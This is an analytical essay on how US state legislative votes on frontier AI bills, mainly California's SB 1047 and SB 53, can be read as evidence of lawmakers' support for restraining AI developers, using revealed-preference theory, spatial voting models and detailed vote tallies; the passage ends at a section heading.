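# What legislative votes on frontier AI bills reveal about lawmakers' willingness to restrain AI

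## What a legislative vote can show about preferences

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws that place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly AI models of their time (frontier models). Each bill uses its own thresholds of computing power, cost or revenue to define which companies it covers. Since 2024, US state legislatures have held a handful of roll calls (votes that record each member's choice by name) on these bills, and most of the tallies were lopsided. California's legislature voted on SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, New York's on the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois's on SB 315 in 2026. Congress has held no floor vote on a frontier AI bill, but the US Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws.

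The roll calls behind those tallies record how each member chose between one text and whatever would follow if that text failed. They don't directly measure how far lawmakers are willing to restrain AI. Inferring what a member wants from that choice is an old problem in economics and political science.

### Revealed preference and its critics

In economics, a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses among the available options rather than from what the person says. Paul Samuelson started the approach in 1938. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction that goods give, though most of them thought nobody could measure it. Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the remedy was to define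 preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states.

Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. The central rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, holds that someone who picks X over Y will not pick Y over X on another day when both are available. Economists can check whether a shopper follows this rule because a shopper chooses repeatedly as prices change, and from enough choices they can construct a ranking. But a state legislator may get one or two votes on frontier AI in a year, each on a different text.

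The economist Amartya Sen became the best-known critic of the idea that choices reveal preferences with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) restates the two of his claims that matter most for legislatures: preferences and choices are different things, and an observer has to look at external factors to make sense of a choice. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second claim. A polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were an orange beside it, despite liking apples just as much in both cases. Similarly, a legislator who votes down an audit requirement when it stands alone might accept it once a licensing bill is also pending and audits look like the moderate course.

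A vote also depends on what a lawmaker believes the bill would do. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later food choices badly. Frontier AI bills are long and technical, and a member may vote yes thinking a bill covers only the four or five largest companies, or no thinking it covers every university laboratory. Two members who want the same law can vote on opposite sides if they disagree about what the text would do.

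More recent defenders of revealed preference reply that the theory has always allowed for motives and mental processes behind choices. Hédoin grants that this answers part of Sen's criticism, but finds that the rest still holds outside consumer choice and markets, where preferences may be incomplete and people act at several levels at once. This description fits legislators, who vote as individuals with opinions, as representatives of a district and as members of a party caucus, and who may have no settled ranking of the options on a subject as new as frontier AI.

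Hausman (2012) and Beck both reject the strong form of the theory, which holds that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices. Even without it, votes can serve as evidence about preferences in the ordinary sense, alongside what members say and seem to believe. Votes have an advantage over speeches because a member has to commit to a yes or a no on a particular text.

### One text against one alternative

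Political scientists usually analyse roll calls with a spatial model, in which every policy is a point in space and every member has an ideal point, the policy that member likes best. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, set out a standard version. In its simplest form the space is a line. For AI bills the line could run from no duties on developers at the left to very strict ones at the right. Let q be the status quo, b a stricter bill and x the member's ideal point. The member's dissatisfaction with a policy grows with the square of its distance from x, so the member votes yes when

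−(x − b)² > −(x − q)².

Multiplying out the squares and cancelling x² leaves 2x(b − q) > b² − q². Since b is larger than q, both sides can be divided by 2(b − q), and the condition becomes

x > (q + b)/2.

The right-hand side is the cutpoint, the position halfway between the bill and the status quo. Members above it should vote yes and those below it no.

In a hypothetical case with current law at q = 0 and a bill at b = 3, the cutpoint is 1.5. Members with ideal points at 1.6, 3 and 10 all vote yes, though the bill is exactly what the member at 3 wants and too weak for the member at 10. A yes vote therefore shows only that a member's ideal point, x, exceeds 1.5. A no vote could likewise come from a member at −2, who wants to remove existing rules, or from one at 1.4, who wants more regulation than current law provides but thinks this bill goes too far.

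Further votes on different texts narrow the range of positions a member could hold. Suppose the same members later vote on a bill at 6, again with a status quo of 0. The cutpoint moves to 3, and a member who voted yes the first time and no the second must lie between 1.5 and 3. Weakening a bill to win support makes a yes vote less informative. If a sponsor cuts the first bill from 3 to 1, the cutpoint falls to 0.5 and more members vote yes, but a yes then shows only that a member lies above 0.5, rather than above 1.5.

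A member's vote depends on the alternative as much as on the bill. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001) stress that members compare what happens if a proposal passes with what happens if it fails, and that the agenda fixes the outcome of failure in advance. That outcome need not be current law. If members expect that defeating the bill at 3 will lead to a bill at 2 next year, they compare 3 with 2, and the cutpoint rises to 2.5. A member at 2 who would have voted for the bill over no bill at all now votes no.

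Real members are less predictable than this, so Clinton and colleagues add a random element to each choice. The chance of a yes is then Φ((2x(b − q) − (b² − q²))/σ), where σ measures how much chance matters and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. With q = 0, b = 3 and σ = 3, a member at 2 votes yes 84% of the time and a member at 1.6 only 58%. The formula also implies that votes on mild bills separate members poorly. If b is 0.5, even a member at −1, who would prefer less regulation than there is now, votes yes about a third of the time, because the bill would change so little that chance has more influence on the vote.

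Placing policies on a single line is a simplification. Clinton and colleagues allow for several dimensions, which are often needed to analyze votes on AI bills. A vote can depend on how strict the rules are, but also on whether states or Congress should make them or what they would cost the state.

### From committee to governor

In a state legislature, leaders send a new bill to a committee that covers its subject. The committee holds a hearing, may amend the text, and votes on whether to advance the bill. Bills that cost money often go to a fiscal committee as well. A bill that clears committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber votes. If it passes, it goes through the same process in the second chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the bill returns to the first for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or refuse the changes. Once both chambers have passed the same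 text, it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto usually takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress follows much the same process, except that the president signs or vetoes bills.

The comparison members face changes along this path. In committee, a yes may mean only that a bill deserves more work. On the first floor vote, members can expect the other chamber to rewrite the text, so some will vote yes on a version they would not want as law. The concurrence vote comes closest to the simple model, because the text is final and, late in a session, rejecting it may well mean no law that year. A likely veto makes the vote fit that model less well, because a member who is sure the governor will block a bill can vote for it with little risk that it will become law.

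Many decisions leave no record of how each lawmaker voted. A chamber can pass a bill by voice vote, in which the presiding officer judges whether the ayes or the noes are louder. Clinton and Lapinski (2008), in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994*, matched a century of federal laws to the voting record and found that only 11.9% had received a recorded vote in the House, 7.9% in the Senate and 5.5% in both.

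### Four ways a recorded vote can mislead

Members cast votes partly for an audience. In *Congress*, a 1974 study of how the wish for re-election shapes members' behaviour, Mayhew called this position taking: publicly stating a judgment on something that political actors care about. A member who does this, for example through a roll call vote, is "a speaker rather than a doer". Mayhew contrasted position taking with credit claiming, in which a member persuades people that he or she got the government to do something. Members can claim credit more easily for a dam in their district than for a broad national benefit that hundreds of them voted for. Preventing an AI disaster is a broad and largely invisible benefit, so members have good reason to take positions instead. Mayhew noted that members can also blur their record by voting one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way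 on final passage. Even a vote cast for show indicates what the member thinks voters or donors want to see.

Party discipline and vote trading break the link between vote and opinion more directly. In vote trading, or logrolling, a member supports a colleague's bill in return for support on another. The usual methods assume sincere voting, in which members back the policy nearer their own position, and Clinton and colleagues warn against using estimates built on that assumption to test for logrolling or party pressure. If a yes vote brings a member some reward p, such as a leader's favour or a promised vote on another bill, the condition for voting yes becomes x > (q + b)/2 − p/(2(b − q)). In the invented case, with q = 0 and b = 3, a reward of 6 lowers the cutpoint from 1.5 to 0.5. Leaders can also influence votes through punishment. Kousser (2010), in *What Democrats Must Give Up to Restore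 True Majority Rule*, reports that California legislators who defy their leaders on the fiscal committee can lose their seats on it at once, as Senators Debra Bowen and Jackie Speier did in 2005.

Some members do not vote. *Legislators*, a tutorial on estimating ideal points, lists nine response codes in a US Senate data set, including "Announced Nay", "Present" and "Not Voting", but then uses a model that allows only two responses. Where a bill needs a majority of all members, and not just of those voting, a missing vote has the same effect as a no vote. In an 80-seat chamber, such a bill needs 41 yes votes, so it fails with 40 in favour, 10 against and 30 not voting. Some of the 30 may have been ill or at another hearing. Others may have wanted the bill to fail without having to tell its supporters so, and the record does not show which members had which reason.

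The largest gap in the voting record comes from agenda control, the power of leaders and committee chairs to decide which proposals get a vote. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that the majority party in the US House has held this power as a cartel since the House adopted new rules under Speaker Thomas Reed in 1890, and uses it to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. If so, the majority should almost never suffer a "roll", in which a bill passes although most of the majority party opposes it. State legislatures fit the theory less well. Shor and Kistner found that the frequency of rolls there varied a good deal even where the rules stayed the same, and that Republican majorities suffered them four times as often as Democratic ones.

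Kousser describes California's Suspense File, a list on which each chamber's fiscal committee places every bill that would cost the state more than a set amount, $150,000 a year at the time. The day before a single hearing on a hundred or more bills, party leaders decide with the committee's chair and staff which ones will get a vote. Leaders often amend those bills first, and the rest die without a vote. *Party Power or Preferences?* (Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, 2010) used the cost threshold as a natural experiment, comparing bills that passed through the Suspense File with cheaper bills that skipped it. In the 1993–94 session, coalitions weighted to the right of centre, which the Democratic leaders wanted to avoid, passed 14% of the cheaper bills on the Assembly floor but only 8% of the Suspense File bills. The same legislators also looked more polarised on the Suspense File bills. Kousser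 concedes that cheap and costly bills may differ in other ways, but a comparison of closely matched bills gave similar results.

So the absence of a vote on a strict AI proposal is weak evidence that most members oppose it. In a five-member chamber with ideal points at 0, 1, 2, 2 and 4, the bill at 3 would pass by three votes to two, but if the member at 1 chairs the committee, the bill may never reach a vote. Agenda control also inflates the margins on bills that do get a vote, because leaders tend to choose bills that can pass and trim them so that they will. Clinton and Lapinski point out that near-unanimous votes show almost nothing about how members' preferences differ.

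### A scale of restraint

To judge how much restraint a vote supports, we need to know roughly what the bill would restrain. Proposals for frontier developers range from paperwork requirements to bans, and they can be roughly ordered from mild to severe on a scale of restraint. The examples are invented.

1. Publishing and reporting: a developer must post its safety plan online and tell a state agency about serious incidents.
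2. Outside audits: an independent firm must check each year whether the developer followed its plan.
3. Liability: a developer that neglects required precautions must pay for the harm its model causes.
4. A conditional ban on release: a developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties.
5. Prior government approval: a developer must obtain a licence before it trains or releases a frontier model.
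6. A pause, cap or ban: no company may train a model above a fixed amount of computing power, for six months or for good.

The main difference is between the fourth and fifth steps. Through the fourth, a company can go ahead on its own judgment and be held responsible afterwards, but from the fifth on it needs the government's permission or cannot go ahead at all.

The scale ranks steps but does not measure the distances between them. We don't know whether audits are twice as far from the status quo as reporting, so we can't calculate a true cutpoint for a real bill. A yes vote on a reporting bill still shows that a member preferred reporting duties to the expected alternative, but it doesn't show how that member would vote on a licensing bill. Bills also combine steps, and their details can change the order. For example, a liability rule with ruinous damages may worry a developer more than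 a licence that the government grants to everyone who applies.

A state-law moratorium does not belong on the scale, although its name suggests that it does. It is a temporary block on state AI laws, which Congress would impose through preemption, the power of federal law to override state laws on the same subject. It would stop states from regulating while developers carried on as before. A pause is a temporary halt to the development or training of advanced models. A headline about an "AI moratorium" can refer to either. A senator who votes against a pause is voting to let training continue, whereas a senator who votes against a state-law moratorium, as nearly all did in the 99–1 vote, is voting to leave states free to regulate. The vote against a state-law moratorium does not by itself place a duty on any developer.

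## California's SB 1047: the 2024 votes on safety duties and liability

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was the first frontier AI bill to pass a US state legislature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both chambers approved the final text in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The strictest measure legislators voted on was a conditional ban on release, which is the fourth step on the scale of restraint and much stricter than a reporting rule.

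### What the final bill required

For the period before 2027, the final text covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of these models if the changes took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Most coverage mentioned the dollar figures, including LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* and Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Universities and small companies spent well below these amounts.

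The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

Several of the bill's duties were at the first step of the scale, publishing and reporting. Before training began, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would avoid critical harms. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and give the state attorney general a copy. It also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance each year and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill reached the second step by requiring an independent auditor to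 check the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

The shutdown requirement is harder to place. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to promptly halt the training and every copy of the model under its control. The requirement restricted only how a company could build a model, and no official had to inspect the shutdown mechanism first. It is closest to the fourth step, because a company without a working mechanism could not lawfully begin training.

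The bill's ban on risky releases was clearly at the fourth step. A developer could not offer a model to the public, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court.

The third step was liability. The attorney general could sue for damages and for court orders to stop a violation. Civil penalties applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, a first penalty could reach $10 million.

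The bill did not require a licence or cap training, so it stopped short of the fifth and sixth steps. Wiener called it a "light touch" measure, according to Andrews. That description fits the protocol and the incident reports better than the bar on release. Members could not vote on the duties separately, so a yes vote does not show which ones a member wanted.

### Little open opposition before August

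The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill first, on April 2, and approved it 9–0. According to the committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that version put duties on developers and on companies that supplied the computing power for training. It also created a state body to oversee frontier models and called for a public computing cluster. The Governmental Organization Committee approved the bill 11–0 on April 23, and the Appropriations Committee approved it 5–0 on May 16.

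Wiener was already trading provisions at this stage. He listed a set of amendments at a committee hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit California newsroom. Some strengthened the bill by improving the whistleblower process and clarifying that the attorney general could seek punitive damages. Another deleted joint and several liability, which can require any one of several responsible parties to pay the full damages.

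On May 21 the full Senate passed the bill 32–1. Seven of the 40 senators did not vote, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The text was still changing when they voted. Wiener added the $100 million cost test in June, and *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a history of the bill by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists ten amended versions, five of them from after the Senate's first vote.

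The bill then passed the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee 8–0 on June 18 and its Judiciary Committee 9–1 on July 2. Across the five committee votes to advance the bill from April to July, members cast 42 yes votes and one no vote. Another 14 votes went unrecorded, many of them from Republicans. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows no recorded vote for either Republican on Senate Appropriations. All three Republicans on the Assembly privacy committee also went unrecorded.

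Those three were Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, and all voted no on the Assembly floor in August. Either they already opposed the bill in June but did not vote against it, or they decided over the summer. In both cases, the 8–0 tally overstated the committee's agreement. Open States lists Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, among the eight yes votes in June, but Irwin voted no on the floor, by which time the bill was weaker.

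### The August amendments and the lobbying line-up

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its Suspense File, the holding list for costly bills, on August 7. It released the bill on August 15 by 11–3, with changes that THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. Five of them mattered most:

- The amendments abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state office dedicated to overseeing the law. A nine-member board and an existing agency took over a smaller set of tasks.
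- Developers would no longer make their compliance statements under penalty of perjury, which is a crime.
- The attorney general lost the power to seek civil penalties for a violation that had neither caused harm nor created an imminent threat. Court orders remained available before any harm occurred.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, a familiar standard in negligence law, where earlier drafts had asked for "reasonable assurance" that the harms would not happen.
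- Someone who modified another company's model became responsible for the result only after spending more than $10 million on the modification.

The bill kept the audits, the shutdown capability and the bar on release, so its position on the scale did not change. But the penalties for breaching its duties were weaker, and the state had less capacity to oversee compliance.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for several of these changes. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the new agency and limited pre-harm enforcement. On August 21 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill, but its letter was the clearest example of the amendments changing someone's position.

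OpenAI came out against the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 would slow innovation and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developer cannot control what others do with them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce campaigned against the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, broke with most of the industry on August 26 and said California should probably pass the bill.

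The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Several prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, backed them. At a briefing that week, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Bengio said competition for profit and market share would keep companies from solving the risks on their own.

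Some of the most awkward opposition for Democratic legislators came from Democrats in Congress. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that methods for testing models for catastrophic risks were still immature, that the bill neglected more immediate harms, and that it would hurt open models and push companies out of the state. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, announced her opposition the next day. By the time the Assembly voted, the bill had drawn both criticism and praise from national figures (Ghaffary, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*).

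### How 41–9 became 48–16

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by an official vote of 48–16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the totals and the name of every member who voted, and a corrected edition, the *Assembly Journal* (2024), has the same totals and names. News outlets and commentators reported the result as 41–9, 45–15, 48–15 or 49–15.

Most of the confusion comes from a rule that lets Assembly members vote after the result is known. Under Rule 104 of the chamber's 2023–24 rules, as reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, members who were absent for a vote may have the clerk add theirs until the Assembly adjourns for the day, provided nobody objects and the outcome doesn't change. Rule 106 lets members switch a vote they have already cast, on similar conditions. *Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2022) describes only the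 chambers' own rules, but state law appears stricter. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9925* adds that a late vote needs the consent of four fifths of the house. Presumably a chamber in which nobody objects has given that consent.

LAist reported the 41–9 figure that afternoon, and it was probably the count when the presiding officer announced the result. The other figures, except 49–15, fit a total that grew as members added their votes, from 50 (41–9) to 60 (45–15), 63 (48–15) and 64 (48–16). The 49–15 figure also totals 64, so one member might have switched from yes to no. But the Journal records vote changes on two other bills that day and none on SB 1047, so a reporting error is more likely.

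A bill needs 41 yes votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, however many members vote. If a bill is short, any member can move a "call of the Assembly" before the result is announced, which locks the doors and sends officers to bring in absent members. Supporters can therefore hold a vote open until they reach 41, and they don't need to wait for more. SB 1047 had exactly 41 yes votes when LAist reported its passage, but because of this procedure, that count doesn't show that the bill came within one vote of failing.

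SB 1047 was missing 27 votes at that point, which was also ordinary. According to the CalMatters transcript of the day's session, the presiding officer announced that a bill on school transfers had passed 49–0 and one on firearms and animal cruelty had passed 53–0. Since 77 members had answered the roll that morning, those counts were missing 28 and 24 votes.

The votes that came in afterwards are more informative about the strength of support. Between 41–9 and 48–16, the bill gained seven yes votes and seven noes, an even split compared with 82% in favour among the first 50 votes. The late voters knew that the bill had passed and that, under the rules, their votes couldn't change the outcome, so they came close to pure position taking in Mayhew's sense. Forty-one members passed the bill, and another seven were willing to go on record for it once it had passed. Some of those seven may have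 been out of the room earlier, and the tally doesn't show how many would have cast the deciding vote.

### The final votes by party

The Journal does not print party labels, so this breakdown of the Assembly vote comes from matching the names it lists to the members' parties. One of the 80 seats was vacant.

| Assembly, August 28, 2024 | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 46 | 2 | 48 |
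| No | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not voting | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 62 | 17 | 79 |

About three quarters of the Democrats and an eighth of the Republicans voted yes. The two Republicans who did, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, were about to leave the Assembly and faced no primary there. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mathis told colleagues before the vote, "You have to put guardrails."

The seven Democrats who voted no were Irwin, Jasmeet Bains, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. Low represented part of Silicon Valley. Personal hostility to Wiener probably does not explain their votes, because all seven had voted for his bill on pharmacy benefits less than an hour earlier. They also broke with their own leader, Speaker Robert Rivas, who voted for SB 1047, so any pressure from the leadership did not prevent open dissent.

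The Senate voted the next day to accept the Assembly's changes. Reports gave the tally as 29–9 or 30–9, and FastDemocracy's action history lists 30–9. The Senate's rules on late votes are stricter than the Assembly's. Micheli explains that senators may not add or change a vote after the result is announced, except that the President pro Tempore and the Minority Floor Leader may add one if official duties kept them from voting. A late yes from one of those two would explain the difference.

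The two Senate votes allow a before-and-after comparison that the Assembly, with its single floor vote, does not.

| Senate vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, before the Assembly's amendments | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| August 29, after them | 30 | 9 | 1 |

Between the Senate's May and August votes, the noes rose by eight and the yes votes fell by two, even though the bill had become milder, which lowers its cutpoint and should win it more votes. The simplest explanation is that six senators who had not voted in May voted no in August and two others switched from yes to no, but the totals can't rule out more movement in both directions. The Senate had nine Republicans by late August, matching the number of noes, which suggests a party-line vote but doesn't prove one.

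The amendments may still have kept the bill from losing more votes. The opposition campaign peaked between the two votes, and senators who knew little about the bill in May had heard from OpenAI and members of Congress by August. In May, senators could also pass the bill expecting the Assembly to rewrite it, but by the August 29 vote the text was final and the session had two days left. Rejecting it then would almost certainly have meant no frontier AI law that year.

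For that reason, the August votes are better evidence of support for restraint than the 32–1 vote in May, despite the smaller margin. Majorities in both chambers chose a bill with audits, liability and a conditional ban on release over no new law in 2024. However, a yes vote was less risky because Newsom had not said whether he would sign the bill and prominent Democrats were publicly asking him to veto it.

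### The members who did not vote

Fifteen of the Assembly's 79 members cast no vote on SB 1047, and California's voting records make these gaps hard to interpret. CalMatters (2024) analyzed more than a million votes since 2017 and found that the legislature's website marks every missing vote "No Vote Recorded", whether the member abstained, was away or was present but didn't vote. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) lists the three Republicans on the Assembly privacy committee as "Absent", but the legislature's website doesn't make that distinction, so the label may be more precise than the official record supports.

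Two of the fifteen missing votes were those of Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, both Democrats, whom the Assembly had excused because of illness. Ortega had voted for the bill in committee in June, so at least one of the fifteen was probably a supporter. CalMatters (2024) later looked at legislators who had missed more than a quarter of their votes that year and found that most cases involved excused absences for illness or family matters.

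Absence does not explain why the other thirteen members, seven Democrats and six Republicans, did not vote on SB 1047. All of them had answered the morning roll call, and the Journal shows that they all voted yes on the bills immediately before and after it. Whether they cast those votes at the time or added them later in the day, they could have voted on SB 1047 too.

One of the thirteen, Stephanie Nguyen, was presiding during the vote but could still have voted. Rule 104 lets a presiding member have someone else press the voting switch, and Nguyen has votes on record for three bills that passed while Nguyen was presiding earlier that afternoon. The same rule requires every member in the chamber to vote unless the Assembly excuses them, and allows public censure of anyone who refuses after the Speaker asks. The Journal records no such refusal on SB 1047, so it seems nobody tried to enforce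 the rule.

Thirteen members without a recorded vote is a high number for a contested bill. On nine other bills that drew at least eight noes that day, between two and ten of the 77 members present had no recorded vote, and on most of those bills it was five or fewer. The highest of these counts, ten, was on AB 2655, which required large online platforms to block deceptive election content. Like SB 1047, that bill put duties on technology companies, but one example is not enough to establish a pattern.

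Legislators describe abstention as a form of opposition. Tom Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* that declining to vote is sometimes a polite way to vote no and sometimes a way to kill a bill without a recorded stance. Insiders told LAist that abstaining is a courtesy to colleagues and may keep them from voting against the abstainer's own bills, while critics called it a way to dodge responsibility. Abstentions often decide whether a bill passes. KPBS (2024) reported in May that at least 17 bills had died that year because members declined to vote.

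The six Republicans who did not vote probably opposed the bill, since their party colleagues voted nine to two against it. Three Republicans had abstained in committee and then voted no, which also suggests that abstaining reflected opposition. Another roll call that day shows how common abstaining was. AB 1780, which barred private colleges from favouring the children of alumni and donors, passed 62–0, but 13 of the 17 Republicans present did not vote, and some of them probably objected to the bill.

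It is harder to tell why seven Democrats did not vote. The other Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill, so hidden opposition is less likely among these members than among the Republicans, and six of the seven nonvoters had voted for Wiener's pharmacy bill that afternoon. But they had reasons to avoid taking a side, since voting no meant opposing Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, and voting yes meant opposing large technology companies and several of the state's best-known Democrats in Congress. Kousser, whose research covers the Suspense File, told KPBS that politicians may think an abstention is harder than a no vote to use against them in a campaign advertisement, but he called this shortsighted.

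The vote-adding rule helps to separate these motives. While the roll was open, a member who did not vote withheld one of the 41 votes the bill needed. Once the bill had passed, not voting could no longer hurt it. Members could still add a yes or no without changing the result, and up to fourteen seem to have done so. Those who still did not vote were either indifferent or did not want a recorded position. Their absence from the final record is therefore better explained by avoidance than by an attempt to defeat the bill quietly.

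A majority of the members present supported the bill, whatever the views of the thirteen who did not vote. Support was 62% (48 to 29) if all thirteen opposed the bill and 79% (61 to 16) if they all supported it. The Republicans' behaviour in committee and on the floor makes the higher figure implausible, and true support was probably closer to two thirds than to the three quarters implied by the 48–16 vote.

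## California's SB 53: the 2025 votes before and after the frontier rules were added

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from the privacy group EPIC calls SB 53 a "pared down version" of SB 1047.

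The history of SB 53 is close to a natural experiment. The Senate voted on two very different versions of the bill, first without rules for frontier developers and then with them. In the Assembly, most of the members who were in office for the 2024 vote on SB 1047 were still there to vote on SB 53, its milder successor.

### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

The law covers two groups of companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold but paired it with the cost of training.

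A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of models the company uses internally.

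The law sets no standard for how good the framework must be. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks, so a company could describe a weak approach and still comply. But the company must follow the framework it writes, so commitments that were voluntary become legally binding.

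The other duties mostly concern reporting. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

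SB 53's frontier rules all fall on the first step of the scale of restraint. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists what SB 1047 would have required and SB 53 does not: safety protocols before training, shutdown mechanisms, outside audits, a ban on releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, and a new state board.

SB 53's penalties are also smaller than SB 1047's, which rose with the cost of a model's computing power. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because developers can face civil penalties for failing to publish a document, while SB 1047's civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat.

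### A computing and whistleblower bill until July

The text the Senate passed in May had two parts. The first would set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups, and would take effect only if the legislature funded it. The second would protect whistleblowers at AI developers who reported a "critical risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The May text did not require companies to publish safety plans or report incidents to the state.

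Wiener added the frontier rules to SB 53 on July 8, six weeks after the Senate vote, according to successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An expert group convened by Newsom had issued its final report shortly before. Until the amendment, the bill's title was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", as FastDemocracy's *SB 53* (2025) recorded in early July. The members of the Assembly privacy committee were the first legislators to vote on the frontier rules. Bennett (2025) analysed the new text for them in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*.

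That committee approved the bill on July 16 with further amendments. The version printed the next day was the strictest form of SB 53. It required an independent auditor to check every year, starting in 2030, whether each large developer had followed its safety protocol. The Assembly Appropriations Committee placed the bill on its Suspense File on August 20 and released it with amendments on August 29. The version printed on September 2 no longer required the audits.

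The bill was amended again on September 5. The privacy committee's analysis lists thirteen changes made since July and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered, ended whistleblower protection for contractors, and dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally.

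The vote totals below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the dates of each version from Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Vote in 2025 | What the text contained | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate floor, May 28 | CalCompute and whistleblower protection | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Assembly Judiciary, July 1 | The same | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Assembly Privacy, July 16 | Frontier rules added, with audits from 2030 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
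| Assembly Appropriations, August 29 | Audits removed | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly Privacy, September 11 | Narrower frontier rules | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Assembly floor, September 12 | The same | 59 | 7 | 14 |
| Senate concurrence, September 13 | The same | 29 | 8 | 3 |

### From 37–0 to 29–8 in the Senate

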